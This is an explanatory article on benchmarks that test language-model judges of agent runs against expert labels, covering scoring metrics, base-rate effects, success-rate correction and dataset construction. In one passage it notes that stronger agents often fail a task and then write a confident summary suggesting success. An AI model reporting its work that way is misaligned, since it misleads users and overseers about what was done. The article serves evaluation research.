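# Benchmarks that test AI judges of agent behaviour against expert labels

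## What a trajectory judge is and how it is tested

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as navigating websites, filling in forms, editing files or operating a phone. A trajectory judge is another language model, often one that can also read images, that reviews the record of an agent's run and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. Developers use judges to score and train agents, so a judge's mistakes affect published success rates and how the agents behave. To measure how often judges are right, researchers collect recorded runs, have people label each one, and compare the judge's verdicts with the labels.

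A trajectory is the record of an agent's run. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, defines it as the interleaved sequence of the agent's actions, states and reasoning, where a state is usually a screenshot. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes the trajectory of an agent that works on goal *g* for *T* steps as τ = (*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, …, *a*_T, *s*_T), where *a*_t is the action at step *t* and *s*_t is what the screen showed afterwards. *T* can range from a handful for a short form to several hundred for a long workflow. A judge is a function that takes *g* and τ and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. Papers also call judges "verifiers" or "autoraters", and "reward models" when their verdicts are used in training.

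A verdict can concern the outcome or the process. An outcome label records whether the agent met the user's goal, which Rosset and colleagues phrase as whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A process label records whether the agent acted well on the way. They compute it from a list of criteria, each worth a maximum number of points, by dividing the points earned by the points available, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. In their example of the two labels differing, an agent finds the right product but hits a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. The agent gets full process credit, but the outcome is still a failure.

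Even labelling the outcome requires judgment. Rosset and colleagues assume that users forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 but not for buying a warranty they never asked for. Sun and colleagues fail any run in which the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even if the answer is correct, which many users might find harsh.

### Why models do the judging

The older way to score an agent is with a rule-based checker, a program written for one task that tests the final state or answer. WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, pairs each instruction with a handwritten test, which might compare a page element with a reference value. Checkers remain common. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes AutomationBench, whose checkers inspect the end state of simulated business applications and look for changes that the agent should not have made.

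This kind of checker covers only one task and needs an environment to inspect, so it cannot judge a stored trajectory whose website or virtual machine no longer exists. Live websites also change, which can break the checker's rules, and *WebRetriever* (2026) lists brittleness and constant maintenance as the main drawbacks of using such checkers there. Many tasks people give agents also have no end state that a short program could detect.

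People can judge such runs, but only slowly, and a training run may need millions of verdicts. Labelling the 1,019 trajectories in the final *OSReward* set took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each trajectory kept. That time covered three annotators per trajectory, a review of disagreements and a second check of the hard cases.

A good hard-coded checker, where one exists, can still be more accurate than a model judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) scored the same 120 completed runs with a hard-coded checker and a language-model judge, and compared both with human verdicts. The checker matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge did so on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items (97.3% against 92.2%), but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The judge did worse partly because it could see less. A terminal window shows only a few lines of output,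 while a checker can query the application's state directly. The case for judges is therefore that they can be used on more tasks and cost less, and their accuracy has to be shown.

A verdict has three main uses. One is measurement, where a benchmark reports the share of an agent's runs that the judge accepts. The examples in *Work Agents* include MCP-Atlas and Finance Agent v2. In MCP-Atlas, a model checks the agent's final answer for each required factual claim and passes the task if the answer covers 75% of them. Finance Agent v2 uses a jury of three frontier models. The survey cautions that such scores depend on the criteria, the evidence and the choice of judge.

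Developers also use judges' verdicts to filter training data. In rejection fine-tuning, they train an agent only on those of its own runs that a judge accepts. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, though they filtered individual steps rather than whole runs. The original agent completed 15 of 96 Android test tasks. Training on all of its own runs raised this to 18.9 on average, and training on only the accepted steps raised it to 26.0. In a parallel experiment on iOS, the agent completed 8 of 52 tasks before training, 11 after training without the filter and 14 after training with it. The filter's three-task advantage is weak evidence on its own.

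In reinforcement learning, the verdict is the reward. The agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned acceptance more likely. Verdicts are also used while an agent is working. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has an agent produce several candidate runs, compares them in pairs and submits the one with the highest score. Pan and colleagues had an agent reflect and try again whenever the judge rejected its attempt. Their preliminary study suggests that wrongful rejections did more harm here than wrongful acceptances, because an agent forced to redo a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time. When verdicts are used to filter training data, wrongful acceptances are probably the greater concern, since each one adds a failed run to the examples that the agent learns from.

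### One item from start to finish

A case from AgentRewardBench, a dataset of web-agent runs with expert labels, shows how a test item works. An agent was told to buy cereal. It put the cereal in the shopping cart but did not buy it, and the judge recorded a purchase.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) built its judge on AgentRewardBench's protocol and lists all the inputs. The judge receives the user's goal, a prompt that explains the judge's role, and the agent's actions in order, with the web address and the agent's reasoning at each step. It also receives the first and last screenshots and the final page's accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page that screen readers use. Most of the screens in between are missing, and much of the text is the agent's own account of what it was doing.

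The judge returns its answers in labelled fields that a program can read. The four fields in this version record whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects, went round in loops and took an optimal route. The developers use only the success field to choose trajectories for training, keeping those marked "Successful" and discarding the rest.

The expert label comes from a person who reviews the same run with the same instruction. The expert marks the cereal run as a failure because the user asked for a purchase and the agent didn't make one. The judge accepted the run, so its verdict is a false positive. Someone who saw only the verdict would have no reason to doubt it. A benchmark would count the run as a success, a training filter would keep it as an example to imitate, and reinforcement learning would reward the agent for stopping at the cart.

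The agent would probably lose credit on the process label too, unless something on the site prevented the order. Rosset and colleagues excuse obstacles outside the agent's control, such as an out-of-stock product, but they deduct points for skipping a required step.

A benchmark repeats this comparison over hundreds of runs, counts the wrongful acceptances and the wrongful rejections, and computes its scores from the counts.

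### From WebVoyager to AgentRewardBench

Judges of this type were in use before there was a dataset to test them, and the first accuracy figures came from work on agents. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, but only 22.3% of them have a stable reference answer. People therefore judged the runs, and the team tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, as a cheaper replacement. The judge received the task, the agent's final response and the last *k* screenshots, but not the list of actions.

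On a subset of 300 tasks, each judged by three annotators, GPT-4V agreed with the consolidated human labels 85.3% of the time when given every screenshot and 75.3% when given only the last. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 with every screenshot and 0.51 with only the last. He and colleagues regard the 0.70 as on a par with the human annotators, who also reached 0.7 among themselves. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the annotators' is a three-rater statistic from before they discussed their disagreements, while GPT-4V's measures agreement with the labels produced after that discussion.

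In the same experiments, switching judges changed the share of runs accepted as successful. GPT-4V accepted 52.8% of the runs by an agent based on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o accepted 55.4%, and Claude 3 Opus itself accepted 61.6%. GPT-4o also accepted more runs than GPT-4V from the other two agents, even though its agreement with people was slightly higher, at a kappa of 0.72.

Later users had to replace the judge model because GPT-4V was deprecated. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still follows the WebVoyager protocol, but uses GPT-4o and a limit of 15 screenshots. The 85.3% figure may not hold for that setup or for newer agents. When *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested the protocol on six web agents, agreement with people was relatively low, mainly because the judge tended to accept hallucinated claims in the agents' final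 responses. Agreement fell further as trajectories grew longer. Rosset and colleagues report overall agreement in that comparison as 78.7% for WebVoyager's protocol and 85.7% for WebJudge, a newer method that leaves out the agent's final answer and ran on OpenAI's o4-mini.

In April 2024, Pan and colleagues studied the judge itself. Their judges read the instruction, the list of actions and, in most experiments, only the last screenshot. On WebArena, GPT-4V reached 80.6% accuracy, and a two-stage judge, in which one model described the screen in words and GPT-4 reasoned from the description, reached 82.1%. Accuracy here meant agreement with WebArena's handwritten checkers, so these numbers are not directly comparable with WebVoyager's 85.3%, although people sometimes compare them.

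The WebArena figures are hard to interpret as a measure of judge quality for two reasons. The agent under test succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have scored roughly 85%. Pan and colleagues also reviewed a sample of the errors and attributed about 30% of those made by the GPT-4V and GPT-4 judges to ambiguity in the task or its success criteria. In those cases, the judge may not have been wrong.

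There was no checker for Android, so the team asked people to judge the runs. On runs from 120 tasks, the best judge, which paired the screen-describing model with the open-weight model Mixtral, agreed with them 92.9% of the time. GPT-4V agreed 90.6% of the time. Some of the runs were human demonstrations from an existing dataset, and about 36% of those failed, so they also needed labels.

The idea of a public benchmark for the judge alone came from work on chatbots. Developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which gives each written answer a numerical score. Researchers had mostly assessed reward models indirectly, through the chatbots trained with them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 of them directly and ranked them. Each of its nearly 3,000 items pairs a prompt with a better and a worse answer. The difference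 is often subtle but verifiable, such as a bug in otherwise identical code. A reward model's accuracy is the share of items on which it scores the better answer higher, and guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts written by people, and models' accuracy on it is about 20 points lower on average.

Trajectory benchmarks adopted the fixed set of items with verified labels and the practice of scoring the judge separately from whatever it trains, but they mostly dropped the pairs. A trajectory judge usually sees a single run and has to decide whether it succeeded, without a worse run for comparison. The 50% floor no longer applies, because the score a judge can get without examining the runs depends on how many of them succeeded.

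In April 2025, AgentRewardBench became the first benchmark to test judges of web agents against expert labels at scale. It used 1,302 trajectories, while WebVoyager's earlier check had covered 300 tasks. The judges it tested included the one from Pan and colleagues. A year later, Rosset and colleagues added human process labels with their own dataset, CUAVerifierBench. In July 2026, *OSReward* extended the method from the web to Windows, Ubuntu and Android.

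## Choosing the score: precision, recall and the share of successes

Every score for a trajectory judge comes from the same four counts. By the expert label a run either succeeded or failed, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. Take Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that had the highest accuracy of the 27 judges Sun and colleagues tested on *OSReward* in July 2026. It accepted 91.1% of the 440 successful runs and rejected 88.9% of the 579 failed ones. In whole runs, that gives:

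| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 401 true positives (TP) | 39 false negatives (FN) | 440 |
| Run failed | 64 false positives (FP) | 515 true negatives (TN) | 579 |
| Total | 465 | 554 | 1,019 |

The scores in common use divide these counts in different ways.

| Score | Formula | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | 89.9% |
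| Success recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 91.1% |
| Failure recall, or specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 88.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | (success recall + failure recall) / 2 | 90.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 86.2% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 93.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 88.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.80 |

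Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.7%, which means two fewer correctly judged runs than the counts give, so they may not have calculated accuracy and the recalls from exactly the same verdicts.

Each recall uses one row of the first table and gives the share of runs with that outcome that the judge labelled correctly. Precision and NPV each use one column and give the share of runs with that verdict for which the verdict is correct. Some papers instead report the false positive rate, which is one minus failure recall (here 64 of 579, or 11.1%), and the false negative rate, which is one minus success recall (here 8.9%).

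F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and success recall. It leaves out true negatives, so a judge that accepted every run on *OSReward* would still have an F1 of 60%. Kappa adjusts the agreement between the judge and the experts for the agreement expected by chance. The experts accept 43.2% of the runs and the judge accepts 45.6%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 19.7% of runs and both would reject 30.9%, so they would agree on 50.6% of runs by chance. They actually agree on 89.9%, so kappa is (0.899 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.80.

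### The same judge on a weaker agent

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of runs that truly succeeded. With π for the base rate, *s* for success recall and *f* for failure recall:

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 keeps the same recall on successes and on failures, but judges 1,000 runs by an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. It accepts 91 of the 100 successes and 11.1% of the 900 failures, which is another 100 runs. Only 91 of the 191 accepted runs are real successes, so precision drops from 86% to 48% even though the judge hasn't changed.

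| Score | 10% succeed | 43% succeed (*OSReward*) | 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 47.7% | 86.2% | 97.0% |
| NPV | 98.9% | 93.0% | 71.4% |
| F1 | 62.6% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Accuracy barely changes in this example only because the two recalls are nearly equal. It is still a poor guide when few runs succeed. In the WebArena figures, a judge that rejected every run by the weak agent would be 90% accurate, which is higher than Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy. Similarly, about 70% of the 284 difficult runs in the OSReward-Hard subset failed, so a judge that always answers "fail" is 69.7% accurate, the same as the best judge. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two, because the best judge scores 69.7% and the judge that always answers "fail" scores 50%.

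Judges that behave quite differently can have the same precision on different benchmarks. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.8% precision and 83.1% success recall for its best judge, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On *OSReward*, GPT-4o's published recalls of 96.8% for successes and 69.0% for failures also imply a precision of about 70%. But successes make up only 27% of the AgentRewardBench runs (356 of 1,302). If that share holds for the runs on which the judges were scored, GPT-4o rejected roughly 86% of the failed runs there, against 69% on *OSReward*, but its precision was no higher because successes were scarcer.

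Recall does not depend on the share of successes, so a recall measured on one set of runs is easier to apply to another. It still varies with how hard the runs are to judge. On OSReward-Hard, both of Claude Opus 4.8's recalls fall to about 70%.

### Matching the score to the use

Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision because false positives end up in the training data during rejection fine-tuning. A false negative only discards a good run, and the developer can usually generate another. They argue that precision also matters in reinforcement learning, where accepted runs provide the main training signal and false positives add noise. They report success recall and F1 as secondary scores, since a judge that rejects too many good runs wastes samples.

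*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of judges on desktop tasks by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, also reports negative predictive value (NPV), the share of rejected runs that really failed. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in rejected runs less likely, so a wrongful rejection discourages something the agent did right. The team therefore treats precision and NPV as measures of reward reliability, and recall on successes and on failures as measures of sample efficiency. It puts reliability first, arguing that more sampling can make up for lost runs but not for wrong rewards.

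That reasoning seems sound, but precision and NPV both depend on how often the agent succeeds. *CUARewardBench* has 139 successes and 133 failures, and in its October 2025 tests GLM-4.5V had the highest precision of any single model, 82.9%. With the same recalls (77.0% for successes and 83.5% for failures), its precision would be 34% on an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. If an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 80% during training, Claude Opus 4.8's acceptances become more reliable and its rejections less reliable, even if its recalls stay fixed.

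Sun and colleagues report recall on both successes and failures because accuracy doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes. In their results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar accuracy (83.3% and 84.5%) and balanced accuracy (84.8% and 84.0%). But Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts 95.5% of the successes and rejects 74.0% of the failures, while Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts 80.9% and rejects 87.2%. Used to filter the *OSReward* runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash would keep about 420 good runs and 150 bad ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 356 good and 74 bad. Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably be the better choice for collecting training data, but Gemini 2.5 Flash might be better for deciding whether an agent should try again, given how much harm Pan and colleagues found in wrongful rejections.

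Balanced accuracy is a reasonable default for choosing a judge before the agent's success rate is known. Youden's *J* is an equivalent score, calculated as *s* + *f* − 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0 for a judge that ignores the run, 1 for a perfect judge and 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agrees with earlier work by Collot and colleagues that *J* is suitable for choosing judges because it does not depend on the base rate. But *J* gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is hard to justify for a weak agent. At a 10% success rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision would be 29% and Claude Haiku 4.5's 41%, despite their similar balanced accuracies.

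Kappa is most useful for comparing a judge with a human annotator on the same runs. Rosset and colleagues use it that way, and also as a target for development. They told an AI agent to revise their verifier's prompts to maximise kappa, and rolled back any change that raised the false positive rate. The second condition was needed because kappa can rise while a judge becomes more lenient. Comparing kappas across datasets is riskier, since the same recalls for successes and failures give a kappa of 0.80 at one base rate and 0.57 at another.

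None of these scores replaces the four counts. A reader who has both recalls and the base rate can calculate every other score in the table and recompute precision for their own agent.

### Two percentages with the wrong denominator

Lù and colleagues observe that no judge in their study exceeds 70% precision, and conclude that "30% of trajectories are erroneously marked as successful". The 30% is a share of the accepted trajectories. At the same 27% base rate, their GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted about 14% of failed trajectories, or about 10% of all trajectories, which is a third of the rate a literal reading of the sentence suggests. Their point about fine-tuning still holds, because about 30% of a training set filtered by this judge would be failed runs.

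Rosset and colleagues make a different slip when they re-check labels from AgentRewardBench. An expert reviewed 30 runs that the original annotators had marked as successful and considered 8 of them failures. That share, about 0.27, is one minus the precision of the labels. Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but a false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that were marked as successful.

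The two rates can differ widely. The 30 runs came from 312 that the agent had ended by itself and the annotators had marked as successful. If 27% of all 312 were wrong and every other label in the dataset were right, 83 of 1,029 truly failed runs would carry a success label, a false positive rate of 8%. The real rate can't be computed from this sample because the expert did not re-check any runs labelled as failures. In their main results, Rosset and colleagues use "false positive rate" in its usual sense, so the 0.27 is not comparable with the rates they report for the judges they tested.

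### Correcting a measured success rate

When a benchmark reports the share of runs that a judge accepts, that share mixes real successes with failures that slipped through. Writing *a* for the share accepted:

*a* = π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)

Anyone who knows the judge's two recalls can solve this for the true success rate:

π = (*a* + *f* − 1) / (*s* + *f* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating prevalence from imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

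Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 30% of an agent's runs. The agent's estimated true success rate is then (0.300 + 0.889 − 1) / (0.911 + 0.889 − 1) = 0.189 / 0.800, or about 24%. The numerator subtracts the 11.1% of runs that this judge would accept from an agent that never succeeded. Dividing by the denominator, *J*, accounts for both the failures the judge accepts and the successes it rejects.

The share of runs that a judge marks as successful can be higher or lower than the true success rate. Lee and colleagues show that the judge's false passes and false failures cancel out at a true success rate of (1 − *f*) / (2 − *s* − *f*), where *s* is the share of successes the judge labels correctly and *f* is the share of failures it labels correctly. For Claude Opus 4.8, this rate is about 55%. The judge overstates success for agents below that rate and understates it for agents above it. It also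 shrinks the differences between agents. Two agents with true rates of 20% and 30% would be scored at 27.1% and 35.1%, which reduces a 10-point gap to 8 points.

A judge's false positives and false negatives can offset each other in the success rate, even though the individual verdicts are still wrong. On *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 465 runs when 440 succeeded, which overstates the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, but 103 of its verdicts are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) makes the same distinction for a judge of product and film recommendations, whose 8 false positives and 16 false negatives largely offset each other. Such a judge may be accurate enough to estimate a success rate but still unsuitable for filtering individual results.

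The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones. The share of successes can differ, which Lee and colleagues consider the correction's main advantage over a family of methods called prediction-powered inference. The basic version of those methods takes the average gap between human and judge verdicts in the labelled set and adds it to the judge's success rate on the new runs. The gap on *OSReward* is −2.5 points, so that version would correct 30% to 27.5%. If the judge's recalls are the same on the new runs, 27.5% is too high, because the gap was measured on a set with many more successes.

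It is doubtful that a trajectory judge's recalls carry over from one agent to another. Lù and colleagues report each agent's success rate according to experts and according to a GPT-4o judge. On WorkArena++, a set of tasks in workplace software, the experts gave agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o the same success rate, 18.4%, but the judge gave them 20.7% and 11.5%. If its recalls were the same for both agents, it should have accepted roughly equal shares of their runs. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, at 42.3% against 33.3%, but the judge reversed the order, at 50.0% against 52.6%. A correction that uses one pair of recalls for all agents cannot fix this reversal, because it preserves the order of the raw scores for any judge better than chance. The percentages fit fewer than 100 runs per agent in each case, so chance may explain part of these differences.

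The difficulty of the test cases matters just as much. For the same 30% acceptance rate, the estimated success rate is 24% using recalls from the full set, but slightly below zero using recalls from OSReward-Hard.

Fiedler studied this failure in comparisons between models. A mismatch in error rates produces a bias proportional to 1/*J*, so the bias is larger when the judge is weak. In one simulation, *J* was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and a correction that used shared error rates did worse than no correction. Real judges had similar problems on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, *J* was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. One biology comparison produced a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately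 for each model under comparison, which means paying for labels on each one.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is probably the best example to follow when applying the correction. In that study, GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers as similar or not. The team measured its recall on each class using 164 labelled pairs (61 of 70 and 91 of 94), included the uncertainty in those figures in the final intervals, and listed the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

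A shortage of labels weakens other uses of the formula. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only 3 labelled negatives for one of its catalogues, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applied the formula to a judge that looks for defects in the conversations of customer-facing transaction agents. The judge flagged nothing in the main batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects there, and no correction can recover a rate from a judge that flags nothing. For other batches, the paper gives only a rough multiplier of three to six, because nobody had measured the judge's specificity. It also measured recall over patterns of defects, although the rate to be corrected was per turn.

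### How much a sample can settle

Even a correctly computed score is uncertain because it comes from a finite sample of runs. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions that remains usable when samples are small.

| Sample | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs with success labels, re-checked by Rosset and colleagues | 8 labels judged wrong (27%) | 14% to 44% |
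| 106 runs from CUAVerifierBench, judged by Rosset and colleagues' verifier with GPT-5.2 (April 2026) | about 93 correct (88%) | 80% to 93% |
| 1,019 runs from *OSReward*, judged by Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 916 correct (90%) | 88% to 92% |

Recall is calculated from fewer runs than accuracy because it uses only the successes or only the failures. Claude Opus 4.8's intervals are still fairly narrow, at 88% to 93% for success recall and 86% to 91% for failure recall. For the 106 runs, the published rates fit a split of 17 successes and 89 failures, so the verifier's success recall of 69% comes from accepting about 12 of 17 successful runs. Its interval is much wider, from 47% to 87%, and collecting more failed runs would not narrow it.

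When two judges score the same runs, any difference in their accuracy comes from the runs on which they disagree. Sun and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.71 between top judges, which implies disagreement on some 14% of runs, or nearly 150. One judge would need to be right on about 24 more of those runs than the other, a lead of 2.4 points in accuracy, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The published gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and the next two judges is 0.2 points. On balanced accuracy, the older Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 90.2% to 90.0%. Sun and colleagues are right to interpret their results as identifying a top tier rather than a single best judge.

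These intervals are probably too narrow, for two reasons. First, benchmarks often include several agents' runs on the same task (AgentRewardBench has only 351 tasks), and a confusing task may make the judge fail on all of them. Resampling whole tasks instead of single runs would account for this, much as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers. Second, judges are not fully repeatable. Rosset and colleagues saw their verifier's kappa range from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, so a single evaluation can make a change look like an improvement when it is not.

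A corrected success rate inherits the uncertainty of both samples. With *n* runs by the new agent, *m*₁ labelled successes and *m*₀ labelled failures, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately:

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

If Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 150 of 500 runs, the raw success rate would be 30%, with an interval of about 26% to 34%. Correcting that rate with the *OSReward* labels would give 24%, with an interval of 18% to 29%. The raw interval is narrower and does not contain the corrected estimate. With only 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, the corrected interval would widen to almost 11 percentage points either side of the estimate.

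The formula also shows how to divide a labelling budget between failures and successes. Most of a weak agent's runs are failures, so the failure-recall term dominates. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, this example would need about 2.6 labelled failures for every labelled success.

Sometimes it is better to skip the judge and have people label the agent's own runs. Lee and colleagues compare the correction, with unlimited judge verdicts, against direct labelling with the same number of human labels. For a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's recalls, the correction gives the smaller variance only when the agent's true success rate is between roughly 18% and 84%, so for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, new labels would be more useful on the agent's own runs. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the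 correction to beat direct labelling.

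## Collecting the trajectories

Recall on successes and recall on failures are averages over the runs in a benchmark, so both depend on how its developers chose those runs. The developers decide which tasks to use, which agents to run on them, how many successes and failures to include, and which runs to leave out because they are too long, too easy or too unclear.

OmniGUIRewardBench, one of the main datasets, appeared in March 2026 with a judge called OS-Themis. The dataset's labels come from rule-based checkers. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced another main dataset, CUAStepBench, to test the paper's own judge, also called SeekJudge.

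| Dataset | Date | Runs | Platform | Source agents | Label source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | April 2025 | 1,302 | Web | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-VL | Experts |
| *CUARewardBench* | October 2025 | 272 | Ubuntu | Seven, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Experts |
| OmniGUIRewardBench | March 2026 | About 1,000 | Web, mobile, desktop | – | Rule-based checkers |
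| CUAVerifierBench | April 2026 | 246 | Web | Fara-7B | In-house experts (140 runs), contracted annotators (106 runs) |
| *OSReward* | July 2026 | 1,019 | Web, Windows, Ubuntu, Android | Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models | Trained annotators and senior reviewers |
| CUAStepBench | 2026, after *OSReward* | 278 | Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, web | Not named | Human annotators |

### Tasks

Most of these datasets take their tasks from agent benchmarks. Lù and colleagues used 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks depend on images), AssistantBench (questions that require searching the open web), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (office work on the ServiceNow platform). They left out the hardest level of WorkArena++ because it was too hard for the agents of early 2025.

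*CUARewardBench* uses OSWorld, a set of tasks in Ubuntu applications such as LibreOffice and GIMP, and omits the tasks that OSWorld marks as infeasible. Omitting them makes the labels more reliable. But users sometimes ask for something impossible, and the benchmark can't test whether a judge recognises that an agent is right to say so.

Reusing tasks means keeping their flaws, and Sun and colleagues object that some existing instructions are too ambiguous for a definite verdict. Pan and colleagues found the same problem in WebArena. For *OSReward*, annotators therefore explored the environments the agents would use and drafted about 1,500 new instructions. Other annotators then rejected those that were ambiguous, unanswerable or without basis in the environment, leaving about 800.

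The web instructions may be less new than the rest. The main text describes all the instructions as the annotators' own work, but according to the appendix, the web instructions came from large existing pools, and people then vetted them.

Nearly half of the drafts failed the screening, so scores on *OSReward* apply to clear requests. In practice, a judge will also have to assess agents' behaviour on unclear ones, where people may disagree about the verdict.

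Reusing labels is riskier than reusing tasks. Wan and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judge the roughly 1,000 runs in OmniGUIRewardBench. It disagreed with the checkers' labels on 71 of them. A person then reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with Codex on 48. If those 48 labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score about 95%. Its score could be even lower, because nobody reviewed the runs on which Codex and the checkers agreed.

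Other checkers make more mistakes. On AgentRewardBench, the official checkers marked as successful only 55.9% of the runs that Lù and colleagues' experts counted as successful. *CUARewardBench* avoids this problem by having people label every run, even though OSWorld's scripts had already scored them.

### Agents

All 246 runs in CUAVerifierBench come from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. A judge that does well on them may just be good at spotting this agent's typical mistakes.

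Rosset and colleagues also collected runs by an agent based on GPT-5, but without human labels. In April 2026 they compared existing judges with their own verifier, which used GPT-5.2, on runs by this agent and by Fara-7B. Among the runs that the verifier rejected on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, WebJudge with o4-mini accepted 23% of those by Fara-7B and 49% of those by the GPT-5 agent. WebJudge seems to miss a much larger share of the stronger agent's failures.

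But the verifier's own errors could explain most of that difference. It rejected 31% of the real successes among the human-labelled Online-Mind2Web runs. If its error rates were the same on the GPT-5 runs, about 40% of those it rejected would be real successes, compared with about 5% of the rejected Fara-7B runs. The comparison counts it as a false positive when WebJudge correctly accepts one of these successes. Human labels on the GPT-5 runs would show how much of the difference comes from the verifier's errors.

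The other datasets cover more agents, though the agents are sometimes less varied than their number suggests. Lù and colleagues used four language models but ran them all in the same agent software. The seven agents in *CUARewardBench* include two frameworks as well as single models, and their success rates on OSWorld range from 25.9% to 50.8%. Sun and colleagues ran each instruction with one to three agents drawn from four model families, but their Android runs come only from Gemini and Qwen models.

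The age of the agents also affects how hard their failures are to detect. A judge can easily spot the failure when an agent keeps clicking a disabled button, but it is harder to spot when an agent completes most of a task and then writes a confident summary. Better agents probably fail in this second way more often. This may partly explain why GPT-4o, used as a judge, rejected a smaller share of the failed runs on OSReward than on AgentRewardBench, whose agents are about a year older, although the benchmarks also differ in their platforms, prompts and labelling rules.

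The same model often serves as both agent and judge. In AgentRewardBench, all four models that produced the runs also served as judges, so a model could overrate its own runs. On WorkArena++, however, GPT-4o underrated the GPT-4o agent.

### Successes and failures

Lù and colleagues seem to have kept runs regardless of whether they succeeded. Their 1,302 runs come to about one per agent per task, excluding VisualWebArena for Llama 3.3, which cannot read images. The 27% success rate therefore reflects what those agents could do on those tasks. The drawback is that only 356 successful runs are available for measuring a judge's recall of successes.

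*CUARewardBench* instead selected for a nearly even split of successes and failures, so it measures both recalls about equally well.

Rosset and colleagues don't describe any balancing, but their published error rates imply that about 58% of the 140 in-house runs succeeded, against 16% of the 106 others. The tasks differ, but successes are also probably over-represented among the 140 runs. Those runs come from a task set called WebTailBench, on which the verifier accepted 23% of Fara-7B's 599 runs. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 40% of the 140, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the other task set, the verifier accepted 16% of Fara-7B's runs overall and 18% of the 106, as expected from an ordinary sample.

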